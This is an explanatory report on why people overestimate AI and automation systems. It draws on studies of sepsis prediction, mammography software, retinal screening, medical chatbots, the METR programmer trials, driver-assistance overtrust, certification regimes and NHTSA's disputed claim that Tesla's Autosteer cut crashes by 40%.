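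The per-patient method makes the model look more accurate. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it uses the highest score from the whole stay, but these stays typically lasted under five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Counting every prediction better reflects the work of a nurse who has to respond to each alert. Retraining may reduce the gap. At Mass General Brigham, which had retrained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters, the AUC for individual predictions was 0.84.

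That result comes from *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), which also applied three official definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters. The per-patient AUC was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the definition the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to track the disease.

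The choice of patients mattered even more. Among those admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. About two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. It is much easier to tell a patient with sepsis from one with a sprained ankle than from another seriously ill patient. A hospital that wants to use the model mainly on its wards would therefore overestimate its performance by relying on the overall AUC of 0.89.

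### Computer-aided mammography

Hospitals had earlier adopted software for breast cancer screening before anyone knew whether it worked in practice. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and a radiologist decides whether to investigate them. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first such product in 1998. According to *Expanding Horizons* (Retson and Eghtedari, 2023), its developer had trained it on only several hundred cases.

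Payment seems to have driven adoption more than approval did. In 2001, US radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

The first large study of computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary practice appeared in 2007. Joshua Fenton and colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which had adopted CAD during the study. According to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), CAD led to 32% more women returning for further tests and 20% more having biopsies, but did not clearly improve cancer detection.

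*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the earlier study's results could be explained by radiologists still learning to use computer-aided detection (CAD), or by most of the mammograms being on film. It used 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost the same. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. By then CAD was costing more than $400 million a year in the United States.

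The study was not randomised, so facilities with CAD may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for. But 107 of the radiologists worked both with and without CAD, and their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. The researchers advise caution about this subgroup. Sensitivity may have been lower with CAD because radiologists paid less attention to areas the software had not marked.

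Early laboratory studies of computer-aided detection (CAD) were misleading because they measured whether it marked cancers on selected mammograms. In real screening, only about five women in 1,000 have breast cancer. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, as its most optimistic supporters believed, it would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women screened and make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Radiologists would have to recognize the mark on that extra cancer while dismissing the false ones.

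An English randomised trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), had a more favourable result. One radiologist with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and two radiologists without it found 199, although the single radiologist recalled slightly more women. The trial compared CAD with a second radiologist, whereas the American studies compared it with no second opinion. CAD might therefore be a useful substitute for a second reader in some screening programmes, but the trial did not test whether CAD helps a radiologist who already works alone.

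### A randomised trial of newer software

Researchers have since tested a newer AI system for mammography much more thoroughly. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists look for suspicious areas.

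The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference, which some news coverage presented as a 12% reduction, could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to test whether AI support was at most 20% worse, and AI support met that standard.

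Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity stayed at 98.5%. In an earlier analysis, screening with AI had detected 29% more cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if some of them would never have caused harm, so higher sensitivity is weaker evidence of benefit than a clear fall in interval cancers would be. The saving in labour is more certain, as radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

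MASAI avoided the main weakness of the early CAD studies by measuring what happened to women when radiologists used the software in a working screening programme. Its results may still not apply everywhere. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), notes that it tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country, and that the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. A US hospital where one radiologist reads each mammogram would also be comparing the AI with a different standard of care.

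### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Working conditions can also weaken an accurate system. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if doctors don't catch the damage early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only around 200 retinal specialists, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Medical AI Was Super Accurate in a Lab*. Nurses at local clinics therefore photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist. Google developed a system that could assess the photographs on the spot.

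For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. They found that conditions in the clinics affected the system's performance, the nurses' work and the patients.

Suppose a system assesses 95% of clear photographs correctly, but one photograph in five is too dark or blurred for it to use because the nurse is in a hurry or the room is badly lit. A laboratory test on clear images would still show 95% accuracy, but the system would give a correct answer for only 76% of patients, and 20% would need a new photograph or a trip to a specialist.

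*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* found that the system later performed about as well as retinal specialists in Thailand's national screening programme. Of the patients the system flagged for referral, 79% needed it, compared with 76% for the specialists. The paper still recommended taking working conditions into account when introducing such a system on a large scale.

### A chatbot alone and a person using it

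A correct answer from a medical AI system helps only if the person using it recognises the answer and acts on it. In the randomised trial described earlier, from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in the UK imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten medical scenarios. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%.

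Participants who used a model were worse at naming relevant conditions than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the models did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

Participants did not always tell the models all the symptoms. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. The participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less than when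 they had the full scenario.

The larger loss came afterwards, when many participants left out a correct condition that the model had suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

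Doctors can also fail to make good use of a system's ability. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI did alone.

Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. The researchers scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

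The trial probably exaggerates some of the difficulties. Participants were paid £2.25 to read about symptoms they did not have. Someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully and read the answer more carefully, although a frightened person might do worse.

The models are also old, since the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. A newer model might recover much of the first loss by asking about symptoms the user has not mentioned, and some of the second by stating clearly which condition is most likely and what to do about it. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether the people using them would also do better. Neither the 34.5% nor a newer model's exam score is therefore a good estimate of how well people would do with today's chatbots.

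## Why users trust new systems too much

Overtrust means relying on a system more than its performance warrants. Users who overtrust a system accept its wrong answers, give it tasks it does badly, or keep using it when it slows them down. This differs from the mistake in the chatbot trial described above, where people often failed to use a correct answer.

Users can trust a new system too much even if the developer's claims are accurate, because they also judge it by the few results they see. They tend to judge the range of its abilities as they would judge a person's. They check its work less while nothing goes wrong, and they may think their own work is going faster because it feels easier.

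### Judging AI like a person

Someone who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly add two numbers, so one success on a hard task is good evidence that a person can do many easier ones. It is weaker evidence about a language model, which may answer questions that few people can but fail ones that most people find easy.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise about language models, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Participants first estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they left their estimate unchanged.

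Correct answers sometimes misled users. People who saw Llama-2 answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it would get a line of arithmetic right, but it got the arithmetic wrong. The model also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed one about whether stabbing someone or taking away a son's games was clearly wrong.

A model that can answer more questions may serve its users worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user who recognises the first model's limits asks it only about arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. A user who assumes the second model can do all three, and asks about each equally often, gets wrong answers a third of the time.

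The researchers looked for this effect in real models by training a program on the survey responses and using it to estimate what people would expect of eight language models. They scored each model by how well these expectations matched its answers. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569 out of 1, when right and wrong answers counted equally. But it had the worst score, 0.379, when errors counted so heavily that a user would want to be 99% sure before relying on an answer, while the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

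The scores at the 99% level depend almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers. They imply that people gave GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, and Alpaca's about 61%. That difference is small and comes from only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the ranking is weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more. The evidence is clearer that people expected each of the eight models to succeed on many of the questions it failed.

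In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people assume that tasks difficult for humans are also difficult for AI. They measured the difficulty of 414 maths problems from an international school test by the share of people who got each one wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems and people solved 67%. Whether ChatGPT solved a problem was unrelated to how difficult people found it.

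The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results as accurately as they could. On average, participants expected it to be right 80% of the time, which was almost exactly correct. But they expected about 90% accuracy on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest.

In this experiment, people overestimated AI on easy tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so judging AI by how hard tasks are for humans doesn't necessarily make people overestimate it on average. But if they mainly gave it tasks they felt sure it could do, they would overestimate it on those tasks on average. Someone who gave ChatGPT only the easiest problems would expect it to get 90% right, but it would get about 82%.

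Participants also raised their expectations more when ChatGPT solved a harder problem. The estimated effect implies that solving a problem nearly everyone failed raised expectations about 13 points more than solving one nearly everyone got right. However, the researchers asked only about ChatGPT's chances on another hard problem, so this result does not show that seeing AI solve a hard problem makes people trust it with easy tasks.

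A second experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux came closer to testing this. People solved 78% of the problems in one set and 23% in another, while the AI solved 66% in both. Participants chose between a person and the AI 60 times, learning each time whether their choice had succeeded. They then decided who should do ten more problems of each kind. The best plan was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which would give an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for the AI alone.

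When the AI had a name and seemed to type its answers, 34% of participants gave it both kinds of problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result suggests that a humanlike design can encourage overtrust.

The same habit can also reduce trust too much. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents some mistakes by Dewey, a parenting chatbot whose answers were mostly very useful. The mistaken answers were all equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might plausibly make and others were stranger. Afterwards, 49% of those who had seen the plausible mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who had seen the stranger ones.

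People expect an AI's choices to resemble their own, even when the choice is a matter of preference and has no correct answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose for a user in problems about risk, patience and generosity. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals' predictions also leaned towards their own choices. Someone who makes this mistake may let an AI make decisions that they would have made differently.

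One experiment found less evidence that people hold AI to human standards. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

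The average bid fell from 27 cents to 24 and then 21 as the number of failures increased. But it was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the maths experiments, Dreyfuss and Raux also found that difficulty mattered less after a failure than after a success, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Overtrust depends mainly on what people infer from successes, and Anthis and colleagues did not vary the successes separately.

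### Why people stop checking

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews psychologists' research on trust in machines, which began long before language models existed. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (relying on it too little). Later researchers, including Lee and See in 2004, separated trust (an attitude) from reliance (a behaviour). Trust makes people more willing to rely on a system, but so does wanting to save time or reduce their workload. A busy clerk may therefore accept a program's output without fully trusting it.

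Even a user who reasons sensibly can rely on a system too much. Suppose that checking an answer takes one minute and a missed error wastes 100 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile if the system fails more than 1% of the time. A user who starts with no idea of the failure rate might estimate it as 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* correct answers in a row, a formula that goes back to the mathematician Laplace. After 99 correct answers, the estimate falls just below 1% and the user stops checking.

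If the system's true failure rate is 2%, this user should have kept checking. But the chance of 99 correct answers in a row is 0.98⁹⁹, or about 13.5%, so roughly one user in seven will stop checking then. Because these users no longer look for errors, they will keep overestimating the system unless they can trace later damage back to it. Users who see an early error keep checking, so their estimates get closer to the true rate. As a group, the users who keep the system will overestimate it, even though none of them started with a bias.

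Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, cite a theoretical study by De Véricourt and Gurkan showing that people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because of how they choose what to verify. Qi and Wang also cite work by Bastani and Cachon showing that it can become harder to motivate people to stay vigilant as AI becomes more reliable. This makes sense, because a supervisor who isn't watching a reliable system will rarely get caught.

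A better AI system can lead to worse results if users check its work less carefully. Suppose 10% of an AI's drafts contain an error and a careful editor catches 80% of the errors, so errors remain in 2% of the finished texts. A new version makes errors in only 5% of drafts, but the editor now skims them and catches 40% of the errors, so errors remain in 3% of the finished texts. Qi and Wang's model shows that this can happen over a certain range of AI capability if workers overestimate the AI and cut their effort too much. The model does not show how often it happens in real workplaces.

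### Drivers who treat their cars as self-driving

Partial driving automation steers the car and controls its speed in some conditions, but the driver has to stay alert and be ready to take over at any moment.

*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) surveyed about 200 regular users of each of three systems: General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Tesla's Autopilot. All three groups said they were more likely to do things unrelated to driving when the system was on than when they drove unassisted. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) gives eating and texting as examples, and reports that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

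Some of these drivers had already received a clear warning. Super Cruise and Autopilot can lock out a driver who ignores alerts. Fierce Sensors' *Many US drivers treat their partially automated cars as fully self-driving* reports that 40% of the two systems' users said the system had at some point switched off while they were driving and would not reactivate.

With about 200 people in each group, chance cannot explain the gap between ProPILOT Assist and the other two. But the systems work differently and may attract different buyers, and drivers who distrusted a system had probably stopped using it regularly. The survey also relies on what drivers said about themselves. It is good evidence that many regular users overestimate these systems, but not that long trouble-free use is the cause. Researchers would need to record new owners' attention over several months to find out.

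### What a product name suggests

A system's name can affect expectations before anyone uses it. In 2019, IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five partial automation systems (IIHS, *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*). The drivers were not told which carmaker used each name or anything else about the systems (AASHTO Journal, *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get ‘Confused’ by Vehicle Automation Technology*). Each driver answered questions about two names chosen at random.

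InsideEVs' *IIHS* reports that 48% of people asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% for "ProPilot Assist" and 27% for "Super Cruise". It also reports that 6% thought it would be safe to nap while using "Autopilot", about twice the share for the other names.

Because IIHS assigned the names at random, differences between the participants cannot explain these results. But "Autopilot" was already well known in 2019, so some of the effect may come from Tesla's reputation and advertising rather than the name itself.

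The names were also a poor guide to what the systems could do. Super Cruise is designed for hands-free driving, according to Axios' *Drivers have "poor understanding" of limits of self-driving car technology, IIHS finds* (2022), while Tesla told Autopilot users to keep their hands on the wheel. Yet people thought letting go of the wheel was safer with Autopilot than with Super Cruise. Among regular users, who knew their own system, those with Super Cruise were the most confident in it. A name may therefore affect trust most among buyers and new drivers, while the system's design matters more once people have used it.

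### Expecting AI to save time

People also overestimate how much time AI will save them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message. One group of Americans predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot. Members of a second group were randomly assigned to do the tasks alone or with GPT-4o.

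| Average per task | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort (7-point scale) | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort (7-point scale) | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People accurately predicted their speed without AI but thought they would be twice as fast with it as they really were. The actual time saved was small enough to be due to chance. On the easier half of the tasks, people took 70 seconds with AI and 60 without it. Writing the request took longer than reading the answer, and could by itself take longer than doing an easy task by hand.

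The chatbot did make the tasks feel easier, which might lead users to think it also made them faster. This cannot fully explain the predictions, though, because the people who made them had not just done the tasks with AI. The evidence on effort is also mixed, since in another of the experiments, participants who chose to use AI reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone.

All the tasks took less than five minutes, and the chatbot was a separate box on a survey page. The results therefore provide little evidence about long tasks, or about AI that a program offers automatically. Yu and colleagues also note that paid survey participants may behave differently from people with more at stake.

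### A trial with experienced programmers

METR's programming trial, mentioned earlier, tested whether people could judge how much time they saved on long, professional tasks. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects had strict quality standards and averaged more than a million lines of code.

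Each programmer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether to allow AI on each task, allowing it on 136 of 246. On those tasks, programmers could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took two hours on average, and the programmers earned $150 an hour.

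| Effect of allowing AI | Change in time per task |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it. Afterwards they believed they had needed 80 minutes, but they had needed 119.

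The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the size of the slowdown is fairly uncertain. The programmers clearly misjudged the effect, though, because even if AI added only 2%, their estimate after the trial was 22 points too favourable.

The programmers were wrong about the difference AI would make, but they had a good idea of which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI.

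Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, but lost time writing requests, waiting for the model and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and one wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before doing it by hand. Becker and colleagues think the programmers' deep knowledge of their own projects also contributed to the slowdown, because it left less for AI to add.

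The programmers could have avoided the slowdown by leaving the AI switched off. Becker and colleagues suggest that the programmers used it too much because they overestimated its benefit. Or they may have accepted slower work because it was easier. One programmer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", but another noticed no difference, and the researchers list this explanation as uncertain. After the trial, 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor, which suggests that they valued something about it besides speed. Valuing something else could explain why they kept using AI, but not why they thought it had saved them 20% of their time. Mistaking ease for speed would explain both, although the trial did not test this directly.

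The trial covered one kind of work with early-2025 tools. Becker and colleagues warn against assuming the same slowdown for new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

### Evidence from later tools

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own shows that AI saved time.

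METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

Researchers can miss a large gain if programmers leave the tasks that AI speeds up out of an experiment. Suppose AI halves the time a programmer needs for 30% of the work and makes no difference to the rest, saving 15% of the time overall. If the programmer leaves that 30% out of the experiment, the researchers will find no time saving.

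METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made programmers less willing to work without AI. Some of them ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so it was hard to measure how long each task took. METR thinks AI was likely speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

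Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, managers and other technical workers. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times depending on how METR asked. The two can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that would have taken a long time by hand but are not worth much. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive chart that would otherwise have taken a week but that the project hardly needs.

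METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and corrected their estimates. They may also have corrected too far, done different kinds of work, or had less freedom to switch to tasks that suit AI. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

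The survey has other weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. The median respondent recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers in METR's first trial. The respondents were different people doing different work, so they may be right, but nobody measured their output at the time.

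METR's first trial therefore shows that experienced programmers misjudged how AI affected their work in early 2025. Later evidence suggests that AI has probably brought real gains since then, but their size is uncertain, so it is unclear whether programmers still overestimate them.

### Whether experience corrects overtrust

Experience did little to correct the programmers in the first trial, who lowered their estimate of the time saved only from 24% to 20%. Becker et al. also found no clear improvement in results over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. He et al. found no evidence that people with more experience of AI predicted GPT-4o's choices better.

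A little experience with AI can even increase users' excessive trust in it. In their last experiment, Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with AI and others do two alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The group that started with AI was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although it was. The researchers measured these effects immediately afterwards, so they may not last.

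People learn more from clear feedback. In the maths experiment with 60 choices, participants saw at once whether each choice had succeeded, and labels showed the type of each problem. By the end, 55% had found the best way to divide the work, or 73% if the AI appeared as a black box.

Programmers rarely get feedback about speed, because they do each task only once, with AI or without it, and never see how long it would have taken the other way. If task times typically differ from the average by a factor of two, a programmer would need to time about 250 tasks with AI and 250 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 19% slowdown. At two hours each, that is roughly half a year of full-time work, and the tools would probably have changed by then.

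Rare failures are even harder to learn from. Suppose a driver covers 10,000 miles a year in a car whose driver-assistance system makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles on average. If nobody intervened and every mistake led to a crash, the car would crash about 50 times as often as human drivers did in the 2013 figures above. Yet the driver has a 37% chance (*e*⁻¹) of seeing no mistakes in the first year.

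A driver who sees the system make no dangerous mistakes in the first year may reasonably feel that it has proved itself. If the driver then starts to look away from the road, they will also miss minor mistakes that could have warned them. Together, 10,000 drivers with the same car would experience about 10,000 dangerous mistakes in the first year, but about 3,700 of the drivers would experience none. Their combined records would show the danger long before most drivers could judge it from their own experience.

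## Why certifiers accept weak evidence

A certifier could detect dangers that no single driver or hospital can, by collecting records from everyone who uses a system. But certifiers usually have to decide before those records exist, and much of their evidence comes from the company seeking approval. Buyers may then take the approval as proof that the system works well, even if the certifier checked something much narrower.

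### What an approval means

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), checks them only once they are on the road. In the European Union, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle or component before it goes on sale, according to a comparison of the two systems by RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The American process doesn't require the government to test a new driver-assistance system before a car is sold with it, though buyers may assume the government has done so.

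A European type approval normally means an authority has found that a product meets the technical rules. Some new products can't meet them because the rules were written for an older design. Under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, an authority can exempt such a product if the maker shows that it is at least as safe as the rules require. The exemption is provisional and applies only in that authority's country until the member states vote on it. It does not mean the authority has found the product safer than a human driver.

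In the United States, nearly all AI medical devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Clearance does not require prospective testing in people, so a device can reach hospitals without the kind of check that revealed the Epic Sepsis Model's weakness.

Small differences can also add up over a series of similar devices. Suppose the first program of its kind finds 90% of tumours, and reviewers accept any successor whose detection rate is at most two percentage points lower than its predecessor's. The fifth successor could find only 80%, although every comparison looked close. The two-point margin is invented, but losses can accumulate under any margin if reviewers compare each device only with a recent one.

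| Regime | What the decision means | How a buyer might misread it |
|---|---|---|
| US vehicle rules | The maker states that the vehicle meets federal standards | The government has tested the system |
| European type approval | An authority found that the product meets the rules, or is at least as safe under an exemption | The system drives better than a person |
| FDA 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one | Trials have shown that it helps patients |

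### The 40% fall in Tesla crashes

NHTSA investigated Tesla's Autopilot after a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016. When NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2017, it stated that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had dropped "by almost 40 percent" after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers the car within its lane. Bloomberg's headline was "Tesla's Autopilot Vindicated With 40% Drop in Crashes", and Elon Musk quoted the finding on Twitter.

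NHTSA did not publish the crash counts or mileage behind the figure. Quality Control Systems Corp., a research firm in Maryland, requested the data in February 2017 under the Freedom of Information Act. NHTSA promised a response by mid-April but did not send one, and the firm sued in June. The agency then refused the request, saying that releasing the data would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". The government released the data in November 2018, 677 days after the announcement.

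Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) reconstructs NHTSA's calculation. NHTSA counted crashes in which an airbag inflated and divided them by the miles driven. The rate fell 39%, from 1.33 crashes per million miles before Autosteer (86 crashes in 64.8 million miles) to 0.81 afterwards (192 crashes in 235.9 million miles).

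A crash rate is only meaningful if the crashes and the miles come from the same driving, and here they often did not. Tesla had supplied the last mileage reading it had for each car before the installation and the first one after it. Many cars lacked one or both readings, and for others the two were far apart. NHTSA counted the missing miles as zero but still counted the crashes that happened during them.

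| Mileage readings around the installation | Cars | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Both, but some distance apart | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the later one | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

Another 135 cars had irregular records that hardly affect the result. The cars in the last two rows had 18 crashes before Autosteer, but NHTSA treated their mileage for that period as zero. Leaving out both rows shrinks the fall in the crash rate from 39% to 11%.

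Even the remaining 11% is unreliable because some cars had a gap between their two mileage readings. These cars drove about 59 million miles during the gaps, more than twice as far as they had driven before them, and NHTSA counted none of those miles. Their crash rate fell by about 77% if Tesla installed Autosteer at the start of each gap, but rose by about 60% if it did so at the end. The missing miles were heavily concentrated in cars with few recorded miles before Autosteer, which suggests that NHTSA overstated the earlier crash rate more than the later one.

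Only the 5,714 cars in the first row, 13% of the total, had complete data. Their crash rate rose from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles, an increase of 59%.

This increase does not prove that Autosteer caused crashes. There were only 32 crashes before and 64 after, and a simple 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 4% to 143%, so the increase is only just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The rates also cover all driving, whether or not Autosteer was on. NHTSA had not asked Tesla for data on the same models without Autopilot, which would have made a natural control group.

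The data could have exaggerated the rise because it leaves out any car that a crash destroyed before Tesla installed Autosteer, along with that crash. It could also have understated the rise. Some of the earlier miles came before Tesla had switched on automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, so the later miles should have been safer even without Autosteer.

Quality Control Systems also had doubts about the data themselves. In its statistical model, cars that had driven further were less likely to have crashed, the opposite of what one would expect. One possible reason is that a crashed car spends time off the road for repairs.

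Using insurance records, the Highway Loss Data Institute reached a third conclusion, that cars with Autopilot enabled had 13% fewer collision claims but no significant difference in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property. NHTSA's data were therefore compatible with a benefit, no effect or some harm, so the agency had no good basis for announcing a large benefit.

### "Ten times safer"

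Tesla now sells a more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It can steer, change lanes and make turns on most roads, but the driver has to supervise it. In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer told investors that a car using FSD was "10x safer". Tesla's board chair repeated the claim in November, at the meeting where shareholders approved a pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion.

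Reuters (2026) examined the figure with the help of 11 traffic-safety researchers and found that Tesla had made the wrong comparison. It compared crashes that inflated an airbag in its own cars with federal figures for crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed. Many crashes that require a tow are too mild to inflate an airbag.

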